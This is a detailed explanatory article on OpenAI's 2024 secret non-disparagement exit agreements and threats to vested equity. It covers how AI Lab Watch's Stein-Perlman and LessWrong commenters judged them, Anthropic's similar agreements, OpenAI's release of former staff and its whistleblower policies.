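# How AI Lab Watch judged OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements and threats to vested equity

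## What OpenAI's exit agreements said and how the company explained them

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was making departing employees promise never to criticise it and never to disclose the terms of that promise. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on what they were doing for safety, had launched less than three weeks earlier. Its founder, Stein-Perlman, described it in *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) as unfunded, unaffiliated and the work of one person, and had stopped maintaining it by September 2025.

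### Vested equity and the two kinds of agreement

Technology companies commonly pay their staff partly in equity, a share in the value of the company. Employees earn it on a schedule, and the portion already earned is called vested equity. The operating agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity, set a default schedule of four years. A quarter vested on the first anniversary, with nothing before then, and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments. Staff tend to think of vested equity as theirs, like last month's salary. When a company takes back either one, it is called a clawback.

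OpenAI's staff held profit participation units (PPUs) rather than ordinary shares. PPUs are claims on future profits, and the Aestas agreement opens with a notice that those profits may never arrive. The units were also hard to sell. They weren't traded on a stock exchange, so holders had to wait for a tender offer, in which a private company lets holders sell. Piper wrote in Vox that OpenAI employees often received most of their expected pay as equity, at a time when investors valued the company at about $80 billion. Many employees therefore had most of several years' pay in an asset they could sell only when OpenAI allowed it.

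A non-disclosure agreement, which is common in Silicon Valley, is a contract to keep information secret. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company, even with information that is true or already public. Some are mutual, meaning the company makes the same promise in return, but OpenAI's standard exit agreement bound only the employee. It also required the employee to keep the non-disparagement terms secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee was quiet by choice or because of the contract. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written after Piper's reports, says that hundreds of former employees were under such terms and that many current employees did not know about them.

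### How the papers worked together

Staff held their units in Aestas Management Company, which in turn held an interest in Aestas, LLC. Section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023 gave anyone who left 60 days to sign "a general release of claims" against the company. Those who didn't sign lost all their units, including vested ones. The cancellation was backdated to the day they left, and they had to return any payments received on the units since then.

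A general release is usually a waiver in which the signer gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened. Section 7.5(c) contains nothing about criticism. But it required the release to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", which let OpenAI decide the wording, apart from a few protected rights such as claims over the company's later conduct. A new employee could read the rule, take it for a routine waiver, and learn only on leaving that the release included a lifelong promise not to criticize the company.

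In the version of the exit letter that Vox published, OpenAI (2024) wrote that a departing employee with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. The release had 25 numbered paragraphs, two of them blank.

Under Paragraph 1, the employee would get only the units that had already vested in return for signing. This is an odd bargain, because a company that wants a departing employee's silence would normally pay for it with something new, such as severance. OpenAI did offer something new to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it fired shortly before his first equity vested. By his account, as the blogger Zvi retells it in *OpenAI #8*, the company offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed, and he refused.

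In paragraph 14 of the release, the employee agrees not to make "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The paragraph has no end date and no exception for true statements, though it does have exceptions for collective action under labour law and for court orders. Elsewhere in the release, the employee keeps the right to file charges with government agencies, but a critical interview or blog post could breach paragraph 14.

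Paragraph 10 required the employee to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. Piper (2024) wrote in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that even acknowledging the agreement would break it. The published paragraph covers only the agreement's terms and the settlement amount, though anyone who explained their silence would probably have to reveal one of the terms.

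Signing did not make the equity safe either. Under paragraph 11, an employee who broke the non-disparagement or confidentiality promise owed OpenAI damages, and OpenAI could recover anything it had given under the agreement, expressly including equity. The terms therefore allowed OpenAI to take back the equity of someone who signed in 2024 and criticized the company in an interview years later.

The Aestas agreement and the exit letter gave employees 60 days to sign the release, but under paragraph 24 it became void unless they signed within seven. Piper found the same seven-day limit in two cases she reviewed. When one employee asked for two more weeks to read the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity" and that the company was going by the book. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Piper consulted, called a threat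 to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

Anyone who still refused risked having their units cancelled, or keeping them but never being able to sell them. Because the company might never pay out a profit, units that couldn't be sold were worth little to their holder. Section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement let the holding company's manager, itself an OpenAI entity, choose which holders could take part in a tender offer. OpenAI relied on this power when one departing employee declined to sign and sought legal advice. Instead of threatening to cancel his equity, it wrote in a second set of papers that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events".

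OpenAI could also buy out a former employee's units at any time, at what the agreement calls fair market value. If it judged in good faith that a member's continued membership was "materially adverse" to its interests, it could remove that member and then cancel their units. Piper summarised the cancellation power as applying to any employee OpenAI dismissed. The Aestas text is narrower because it requires one of a few listed grounds, but "materially adverse" is loose enough that a former employee could reasonably fear it covered public criticism.

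### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would act responsibly in building AI systems smarter than people. In a statement of 4 June 2024, which Zvi reproduces, Kokotajlo wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with OpenAI had made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he did not sign the exit agreement. He and his wife thought hard about it and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical and could not sign, and OpenAI accepted this. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could criticise the company but not reveal its secrets.

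TIME put Kokotajlo's equity at about $2 million. He found it hard to value, and guessed in an online discussion that it had probably made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. Neither figure can be exact, because a PPU has no market price between tender offers.

It is less clear than many retellings suggest that he lost the money. Piper reported on 17 May that he had had to surrender it, and he evidently believed this when he left OpenAI. But he had resigned by about mid-April, so the 60 days ran until roughly mid-June, and OpenAI publicly renounced cancellation in mid-May. If the company kept its word, he still had the units. In his June statement, he describes the threat but does not say that OpenAI carried it out. His case is good evidence that a careful person who read the papers and asked the company about them believed the threat was real.

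### The disclosures and OpenAI's account

Piper published the first report on 17 May 2024, days after the resignations of Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together had led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman AI. OpenAI had not answered her questions by then, but a spokesperson later told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to OpenAI told Piper that this was a change from the policy as they had understood it. When she asked whether it was a change, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

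Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered in a post the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity. He conceded that its exit papers had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation", but said that it should never have been there and that the company was already changing the language. He wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave staff a little more detail in a message that Vox obtained. Kwon wrote that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had caught it about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

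Piper published a second report, with the documents, on 22 May. OpenAI apologised again, said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers, and promised to release former staff from existing clauses, except mutual ones.

OpenAI's defence has some merit. Piper had hundreds of pages of leaked documents and reported no case in which the company cancelled the equity of someone who refused to sign. A clause can also stay in a legal template for years because nobody senior reviews it, which is roughly how Kwon explained this one. But the lack of reported cancellations is also what one would expect if the threat worked. By Piper's account, most departing employees gave in, so OpenAI seldom had anyone to use the clause against.

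OpenAI's answer about tender offers was weaker. Piper asked whether the company had used, or planned to use, exclusion from sales against former employees. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That covers people who had joined a competitor but leaves open what would happen to those who had not signed an exit agreement. OpenAI had told at least one of them in writing that he would be excluded.

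### Who signed, and what a signature proves

Altman signed the Aestas agreement. His name is on the signature page three times, once for the holding company's manager and twice for its members, for whom the manager acted. The exit letter has the names of Diane Yoon, then vice president of people, and Kwon, listed as general counsel. The release has a signature block for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Piper reported that he had signed it.

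Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. Piper wrote, more carefully, that they complicated the leadership's claim of ignorance, and Stein-Perlman also saw a tension with Altman's apology. The cautious reading is the better one, and the strength of the evidence differs between executives. Altman signed an agreement of more than fifty pages. About fifty pages in, one subsection provides for cancelling the vested units of leavers who do not sign a release, and another for cancelling those of members removed on certain grounds. His signature proves that he legally approved these powers, but not that he read the subsections. The non-disparagement clause was in a different document, which Lightcap signed. Chief executives do sign long agreements on their lawyers' word, but a rule that lets a company cancel vested pay is unusual enough that one would expect a lawyer to point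 it out.

Kwon's position is harder to defend. The exit letter is short, the sentence about losing vested units is in plain English, and he was the company's chief lawyer. He may have signed a template without reading it, or let someone else apply his signature, but he cannot easily say the threat was hard to find. As for Lightcap, the first paragraph of the release names vested equity as the only thing the employee receives. None of these documents shows who proposed the wording or why OpenAI chose it. Drafts, legal advice or internal messages from 2019 might settle that, but Vox published none.

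OpenAI did not answer when Piper asked whether Altman's denial contradicted his signature. In his June statement, Kokotajlo called it concerning that leaders who had signed off on the policies said they had not known about them. In an April 2025 court declaration, filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov stated that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, Fortune (2025) reported. According to Futurism's summary, Markov said Altman denied all knowledge of the clause at a company-wide meeting, shortly before Vox published the papers with Altman's signature. Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, when he made the declaration. It is first-hand evidence of what Altman told his staff, but Markov's claim about what Altman knew relied on the same signatures that everyone else had seen.

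## What Stein-Perlman wrote before and after the revelations

In late April 2024, roughly three weeks before Piper's first report, Stein-Perlman sent questions to several AI companies, and published most of them around the time AI Lab Watch launched on 30 April. Stein-Perlman asked at least three of the companies whether they could promise that they did not use non-disparagement agreements or otherwise discourage current or former staff or board members from talking candidly about the company.

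The question came near the end of a long list, mostly about safety testing, security and internal oversight. Stein-Perlman also asked OpenAI a related question, about the policy behind the anonymous whistleblower hotline it had announced for employees and contractors. Nothing in the post suggests that Stein-Perlman knew what OpenAI's exit papers contained. The first question was still a good one, because outsiders can't see a secret agreement and OpenAI could not honestly have made the promise.

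No company gave a substantive answer at first. One person replied in a personal capacity without answering any questions, and Stein-Perlman couldn't reach Microsoft. It would be unfair to read much into this, since the companies had had only a week, and Stein-Perlman wrote that the post was not meant to shame them and that getting answers had not been a priority. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, later sent corrections and clarified a couple of the company's policies, but most of the questions for Anthropic remained unanswered.

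Stein-Perlman made the same demand in an AI Lab Watch post about AI companies' commitments. The post listed several good commitments that no company had made, including never to use non-disparagement agreements "or otherwise discourage people from publishing concerns". This version had an exception for trade secrets and dangerous information. Kokotajlo ended up in much the position this commitment would create, free to criticise OpenAI but still bound to keep its secrets.

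Stein-Perlman's author page on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Zach Stein-Perlman*, dates the commitments post to 31 May 2024, two weeks after Piper's first report and nine days after OpenAI said it would drop the clauses from its standard exit papers. The post was therefore not a second early warning. Its list was still right about OpenAI, because the company's promise left it free to put non-disparagement terms into individually negotiated agreements.

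### The post on the leaked documents

Stein-Perlman's fullest comment on the affair is a short May 2024 post about Piper's second report. It appeared in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, and Stein-Perlman labelled it a low-effort post that might have missed something important. The post makes three claims about OpenAI, some stronger than others.

Stein-Perlman's safest claim is that the documents further confirmed the threat to revoke equity. The exit letter alone shows this, and OpenAI's memo to former staff, which CNBC saw and *OpenAI Fallout* quotes, mentions a non-disparagement provision "in order to retain the Vested Units".

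Stein-Perlman also thought that Altman's signature was in tension with two of his public statements. One was that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". The Aestas agreement let the company cancel vested units, so this statement misdescribed the contract, whether or not Altman had read what he signed. Altman may have meant it as a promise about OpenAI's future behavior.

Altman's other statement was "i did not know this was happening", and his signature is weaker evidence against it. Stein-Perlman allowed that "perhaps he doesn't read every document he signs", but replied that this one seemed quite important. That is a reasonable point, but it doesn't show that Altman knew about the two subsections on cancellation. What he meant by "this" is also unclear. If he meant that his staff were using the threat on people who left, he could have known about the clause and still been telling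 the truth, but if he meant the clause itself, the signature counts against him. Stein-Perlman wrote only of a tension and did not accuse Altman of lying, which is about as much as the documents support.

The third claim concerns Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Stein-Perlman called this misleading, because OpenAI had apparently threatened to do so, or do something equivalent, whenever an employee left. The assurance could mislead even if it was true. If the threat led every departing employee to sign, OpenAI would never have had to claw back any equity, but people who heard only the assurance would not learn of the threat.

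The comparison holds only if the threat was routine. The best evidence for this is the exit letter, which reads like a standard form. "Whenever an employee left" is still a slight overstatement, because a standard form shows what OpenAI normally sent, and some people may have left on other terms. In OpenAI's favour, Altman admitted in the same statement that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. Anyone who read the full statement learned that the clause existed, but not that the company had been using it to get signatures.

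Stein-Perlman used "something equivalent" to mean letting people keep their units in name while barring them from selling. For a former employee who needs the money, this is close to having the units cancelled. But a holder who can't sell still has a claim on any profits OpenAI pays out, and the company might relent before the next sale, whereas cancelled units are gone for good. The two threats are therefore more alike in the pressure they put on someone deciding whether to sign than in what that person would finally lose.

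Stein-Perlman wrote about tender offers again in August 2024. A group of US senators had asked OpenAI to remove any other provisions that could penalise critics, such as by excluding them from these sales. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Stein-Perlman found the reply frustrating and saw "chutzpah" in it, because it did not address the power to exclude people from tender offers, which the senators had specifically asked about.

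But Stein-Perlman was also puzzled, arguing in a footnote that even a ruthless company would gain little from excluding people and something from ruling it out. Stein-Perlman presumed that OpenAI would never exclude anyone, because it would look so bad after Altman's "full stop", but thought the vagueness would leave former employees a little more afraid. That may underrate their fear, since OpenAI had already told one departing employee in writing that he would be excluded if he didn't sign.

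### Whether this was normal practice

Some readers doubted that OpenAI had done anything unusual. In a reply to the May post, a commenter called Dagon described it as pretty standard behaviour for a large, growing technology company. Dagon reasoned that vested equity belongs to the employee for good, like any other asset, so the dispute was probably about equity that had not vested yet. Companies often let some unvested equity vest early for leavers who sign an agreement. Dagon would be "shocked" if OpenAI had taken vested shares from anyone, but another user's reply implied that it had.

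Dagon then asked for a legal description of what someone would lose by refusing to sign, and conceded the point after following a link to the documents in Vox. Dagon wrote that the documents showed OpenAI had credibly threatened to take back vested equity. Dagon had also checked the equity terms from past and current employers, and such a threat did not seem possible under them.

Dagon's concession goes too far in one respect, which is that it calls OpenAI's denial verifiably false. The documents prove that OpenAI threatened vested equity, but not that it ever carried out the threat. Stein-Perlman's "misleading" is the better word, and Dagon's first comment is decent evidence for it. Dagon knew how technology companies usually pay their staff, heard that OpenAI had never taken vested equity, and concluded that vested equity had never been at risk.

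Piper met the same reaction to the first report and answered that the other leading AI companies had no similar policies. As far as anyone has shown, that was true of the threat to vested equity, but Anthropic's case soon showed that it was less true of secret promises not to criticise.

### How Stein-Perlman classed such conduct

Whistleblowers later complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting violations of the law. According to press coverage, OpenAI had even threatened employees with criminal prosecution. In July 2024, Stein-Perlman wrote that he thought this substantially worse than the secret non-disparagement terms and that, unless the reports exaggerated, it crossed "previously-uncrossed integrity lines".

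A user called aphyer replied that the SEC tends to treat any non-disclosure agreement as an attempt to silence whistleblowers unless it explicitly allows talking to the regulator. aphyer also reread the complaint and could not find the word "criminal". Stein-Perlman then edited the post to say that the claim was probably exaggerated, but still thought it "quite bad" if staff had to waive their right to whistleblower compensation. The comparison suggests that Stein-Perlman saw the secret terms as serious but short of the worst a company could do. It does not rank the threat to equity, which the July post does not mention.

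In AI Lab Watch's *New page*, Stein-Perlman also announced a public list of "integrity incidents" at the leading AI companies. The announcement describes none of them, but a reader suggested adding a former employee's account to the list's section on non-disparagement at Anthropic. So Stein-Perlman treated non-disparagement agreements as an integrity issue even at a company not known to have threatened vested equity. By that standard, OpenAI's terms would belong on the list too.

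Stein-Perlman originally wanted the page to evaluate and compare the companies. AI Lab Watch dropped the idea because Stein-Perlman had little confidence in such overall judgements, and even less in ones that could be justified to readers. Readers can still make a crude comparison, since they notice which company has the longest section. One was pleasantly surprised by how short Google DeepMind's section was and asked how much to read into it.

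"Read a bit into it," Stein-Perlman answered, with two warnings. The first was that Stein-Perlman knew more about some companies than others, living in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who heard a lot about Anthropic in particular. The second was that OpenAI and Anthropic talked more about safety and made more commitments, which was good in itself but gave them more promises to break. Elon Musk's company xAI had no incidents that Stein-Perlman knew of, apart from Musk's personal conduct, because it never talked about safety. That didn't show that xAI was trustworthy.

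Both warnings are sound, and secret agreements worsen the problem the first one describes. They stop the people who know most about a company from talking, so the better they work, the fewer incidents an outsider can record. OpenAI's terms became public only because Kokotajlo and others talked and somebody leaked the papers. But declining to rank the companies leaves readers to work out for themselves whether a clause in a severance package is as bad as a threat to several years' pay.

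### The comparison with Anthropic

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, started the argument about Anthropic in mid-2024. He wrote that private information made him confident the company had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He knew of no threat to vested equity, but thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish replied, in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. He said it had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had been removing them since 1 June, after recognising that they conflicted with its mission. People who had signed one were free to disclose that, he wrote, and Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who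 raised safety concerns. Jack Clark, another cofounder, confirmed that this was the company's official position.

Anthropic's change began ten days after OpenAI announced its own. The timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence, though McCandlish did not mention OpenAI as a reason. One commenter complained that Anthropic should have spoken up when the news about OpenAI broke, instead of waiting for Habryka to force it to respond.

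McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka objected that the ones he had seen clearly forbade it. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed that his own agreement did so explicitly. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic did not deny having offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, so Habryka's main claim was right.

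Nanda explained in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had received cash for signing his agreement with Anthropic and had no equity to lose. So, unlike OpenAI's standard release, the agreement gave him something new in exchange for his silence. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered refusing. Anthropic released him when he asked.

Another participant had received two severance templates for a startup, one from a leading law firm and one from an investor, and reported that both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Someone who refused such an offer would typically give up a few weeks' or months' extra salary. Companies also tend to offer severance mainly to people they dismiss, and one employee who left Anthropic in June 2023 was never offered such an agreement. Anthropic's terms therefore probably reached a smaller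 share of leavers and put much less pressure on each, but the secrecy was as bad as OpenAI's.

In the discussion, Stein-Perlman wrote, "If I was in charge of Anthropic I just wouldn't use non-disparagement." Later in 2024, Stein-Perlman's *Asks for Anthropic* asked the company to release everyone fully from these agreements and never use them again, and said all AI companies should do the same. The request was tenth on the list, under the heading "Minor stuff". By then Anthropic had mostly stopped using the agreements, which may be why so little was left to ask for. Stein-Perlman considered Anthropic the best of the leading companies on safety, but still listed its non-disparagement agreements on the integrity page.

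## Whether former staff were in fact released

In May 2024 OpenAI described the release in two ways. It first told Piper that it was contacting former employees "who signed a standard exit agreement" to say that their vested equity was safe and that they were now free to disparage the company. Soon afterwards it announced that it was releasing former employees "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

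Stein-Perlman called the first statement "great news" but saw a possible catch in the word "standard". If many people had technically signed non-standard agreements, the promise would not cover them. Stein-Perlman also hoped to hear soon from various people that they were free.

OpenAI's second statement removed most of the doubt about the word "standard", because it also covered people who had negotiated their own one-sided terms. The exception for mutual agreements probably affected few people. Piper later wrote that it included Sutskever and likely the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that it applied to the Anthropic group and perhaps a few other senior people. But these people had worked closely with OpenAI's leadership, so their silence matters out of proportion to their number. OpenAI could reply that they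 had received something in return for their promise, but it could still have let them speak while keeping its own promise not to disparage them.

OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing "a majority" of them, which may reflect the exception for mutual agreements. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, OpenAI repeated the promise that summer, with the same exception, to five US senators who had asked about the agreements.

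### The gaps in the promise

Readers of Stein-Perlman's post soon found things that OpenAI had left out. One quoted the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who noted that OpenAI had not mentioned access to tender offers or its power to buy units back at "fair market value". Others asked about people who had refused to sign and about what would happen if OpenAI sued someone anyway.

OpenAI promised in its message of 23 May not to cancel anyone's vested units "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", which partly answered the question about former staff who had refused to sign. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo, the best-known of them, within three hours of Piper's first report, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies. That contact is consistent with his having kept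 his units but doesn't prove that he did.

The buy-back power worried people because OpenAI could use it to take former employees' equity and pay nothing. Former employees told CNBC that whenever they received units, they had to declare to the US tax authority that the units' fair market value was $0, and OpenAI could use the same figure to buy them back. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. Later in June, it told staff that it would not enforce any forced redemption at fair market value and would rewrite the documents.

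Tender offers took longer to sort out. In earlier rounds, former employees had usually sold months after current staff, and in at least two rounds they could each sell only $2 million, against $10 million for current employees. People who had joined competitors had to sell through separate private deals. In June a spokesperson told CNBC that all "eligible" people had received offers at the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". OpenAI's earlier answer to Piper had covered only where people worked. The word "eligible" still left the company some discretion.

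Two weeks later CNBC reported new rules under which current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and former employees at competitors would join the same offers as other former staff. If holders wanted to sell more than investors would buy, current staff would still come first. OpenAI did not say whether former staff could join its "donation rounds", in which employees could give equity to charity and get a tax benefit. In August Stein-Perlman still thought OpenAI's internal assurances about tender offers left some ambiguity.

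The best evidence that the change was real came in December 2024, when the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*, reported that about 400 current and former employees could sell up to $10 million each. If the offer was oversubscribed, the limit for former staff could be reduced, but to no less than $2 million. Even the founders of Anthropic seemed to qualify. This largely settles the fear that OpenAI would shut out former staff as a group, but it doesn't show whether anyone who had refused to sign the exit papers took part.

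It is still unclear whether the release binds OpenAI. Zvi doubted that it did, because OpenAI had made no new agreement with the people it released and had received nothing in return, which a contract normally requires. In some of the emails, OpenAI wrote only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which does not rule out enforcing it later. Beth Barnes, a former employee who then led research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noted that her agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, and all she had was an informal email.

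Another commenter thought that OpenAI's announcement was itself enough to release former staff. In practice this is probably close to right. Courts sometimes hold a company to a promise that people have relied on, and Barnes had received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable anyway. Suing a former employee for criticism after such a public apology would also look terrible. But former employees who can't afford a lawsuit may reasonably want more assurance than a good chance of winning.

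### The list of people who had not spoken

On 30 May, a week after OpenAI's message, a LessWrong user called aysja published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, written with Adam Scholl. They had compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff and where they now worked, and estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released.

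They were most alarmed by where some of these people worked. In an early version of the post, they counted at least 12 former employees in AI policy and six in safety evaluations, some of them in leadership positions. The authors found it hard to trust people to evaluate or regulate AI if they had promised not to criticise one of the leading companies.

The title refers to the "warrant canary", a notice on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for its clients' data. If such a demand arrives, the company removes the notice, so clients can infer what happened without the company breaking the law. Aysja and Scholl invited former OpenAI staff who were not bound by non-disparagement agreements to say so in a comment or email. As more people did so, the silence of the others would more strongly suggest that they were still bound.

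Chris Painter of METR, Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service replied that they hadn't signed the agreement. The authors removed them from the post's list of leaders, along with Barnes, who had signed but had recently been released. Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger were not bound either, because they had not signed or OpenAI had never asked them to.

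The 500 were people who might have signed, and the five were people who chose to talk publicly about their release, so the numbers don't show that OpenAI had released one percent of its former staff. AIWI still cited both numbers in 2026. They are a useful record of how few people had spoken up, but very weak evidence of how many had received an email.

Hilton, whom OpenAI had released from one of the agreements, objected that there were ordinary reasons for silence. Some people were taking time to decide what to say, and others did not want to get involved in a public controversy. Most had no wish to criticise their former employer, so the release may not have seemed important to them. He also thought the authors had exaggerated the contract's effect on policy work, where people usually avoid attacking particular companies. But he considered the agreements highly inappropriate and thought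 some legal ambiguity remained.

Piper had better evidence than either side. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had freed them. This is stronger evidence than the size of the group suggests, because she had not picked them for having good news and saw no way for OpenAI to have singled them out for release. Many others confirmed it too. Apart from people with mutual non-disparagement agreements, nobody had told her that they were still bound, although she had given people a confidential way to contact her. The main gap she found was among people who had signed before 2019. They did not reliably get an email, but OpenAI's human resources department released them if they asked.

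One participant was still surprised that so few people in policy and evaluation jobs had said whether they were released. Those who were free had a good reason to say so, since their work depends on people trusting their independence. This is a fair complaint about disclosure but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, especially since a company under this much scrutiny would have taken a large risk for little gain by secretly leaving people out of the release.

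The secrecy clause also made it hard for outsiders to tell whom OpenAI had released, because someone released only from the non-disparagement clause still couldn't reveal that the agreement had existed. One former employee, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, wanted to announce his release but realised that OpenAI's email hadn't lifted the secrecy clause. He asked for permission to disclose the agreement and got it. People who left later may not have had this problem, because some of their emails covered the whole agreement.

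Barnes doubted that the non-disparagement clause had been the main thing keeping people quiet. She had assumed it did not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity, which she had already sold. In her experience, confidentiality agreements mattered more, and so did the informal power of AI companies, which could stop collaborating with critics or make life harder for critics' friends who worked there. Many researchers also wanted to be seen as neutral experts. OpenAI's release did not change any of this.

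### The complaint to the SEC

The whistleblowers' June 2024 complaint to the SEC concerned a separate issue, whether OpenAI's contracts had discouraged staff from going to the government. Their lawyers followed up with a letter to the agency's chair on 1 July. The letter was written on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" people, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

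The lawyers argued that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, and that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected to the agreements' secrecy and to the waiver of whistleblower compensation. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators. The release Vox published partly supports this, since it let people file charges with government agencies. But the complaint also concerned the contracts people signed to get a job at OpenAI.

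Changing the contracts would not necessarily have protected OpenAI from SEC sanctions. The lawyers cited the engineering company KBR, which the SEC sanctioned in 2015 even though KBR had agreed to fix its wording and contact people who had signed the old version.

The outcome of the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC is unknown. A lawyer for the whistleblowers said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). On 1 August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who had long campaigned against restrictive agreements, asked Altman how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced since 2023 and asked for copies of any revised contracts. AIWI wrote in its case study that nobody had publicly disclosed whether the complaint led to any action. The SEC generally keeps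 its investigations confidential, so the lack of disclosure neither clears OpenAI nor counts against it.

### Protection for people who speak now

A release lets former staff criticise OpenAI, but it does not help an employee who wants to report a danger and keep their job. Current employees can use the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which OpenAI (2024) first made public in October 2024. It let staff report misconduct to a manager, human resources, the legal team or an anonymous hotline. The policy banned retaliation and left them free to go to government agencies. But if a safety concern involved no breach of law or company rules, and was about a decision such as a product launch, it went to the team in charge of that decision.

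OpenAI deserves some credit for being the first leading AI company to publish such a policy. AIWI's main criticism was that the legal team, whose job is to protect the company, had too much control over the process. AIWI also doubted that staff could go to court to enforce the promise not to retaliate, because most American employers can dismiss people at will.

OpenAI (2026) replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page one in January. Staff can now report an "AI Safety Concern" even when nobody has broken a rule. The compliance team handles these reports with subject experts and can take them as far as a committee of the board. OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally to give an update within 30. After complaints about retaliation or harassment, it may also check on the person about a month after closing the case.

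AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive of any leading AI company. By AIWI's preliminary count, OpenAI had wholly or partly adopted eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. AIWI had sent OpenAI these recommendations, but the company said it was already revising the policy, so it's hard to know how much influence they had. AIWI still found no clear way to appeal and no binding language on retaliation, and could not tell how independent the compliance team was from executives.

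OpenAI strongly encourages employees to report internally first, but those who do so and never contact the SEC could also miss out on protection under the main federal law for people who report securities violations. AIWI pointed out that the US Supreme Court has ruled that this law does not cover people who report only inside their company. A California law signed in September 2025 protects some AI workers who report serious risks, but a broader federal bill had not passed when AIWI published its assessment. The Information reported that OpenAI and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets.

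The policy also offers little to people who want to speak in public. It lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. Its general terms cover people who work for OpenAI or provide services to it, and only the appendix for the European Union explicitly extends protection to former employees. When OpenAI (2026) announced the revision, it wrote that current and former staff still could not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

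Employees who leak anonymously also risk being identified. According to press reports collected by AIWI, in February 2026 OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and documents, to identify which employees had access to the information.

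## How the episode bore on OpenAI's score

Stein-Perlman scored OpenAI on two scorecards, one from April 2024 and a rewritten one from 2025. There is no known record of Stein-Perlman lowering either score because of the exit agreements. The first scorecard had a criterion on non-disparagement, but it was a small part of the total, and OpenAI may already have had a zero on it.

### The first scorecard and its critic

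The scorecard that Stein-Perlman launched on 30 April 2024 listed criteria, which were things AI companies could do to make their work safer, and gave each company marks on them. Stein-Perlman grouped the criteria into categories such as risk assessment, security and internal governance. Each criterion was weighted within its category, and each category within the total, to give every company an overall percentage. One early reader noted that OpenAI and Anthropic came out as the least bad. Another warned that a company could come first and still pose an unacceptable risk.

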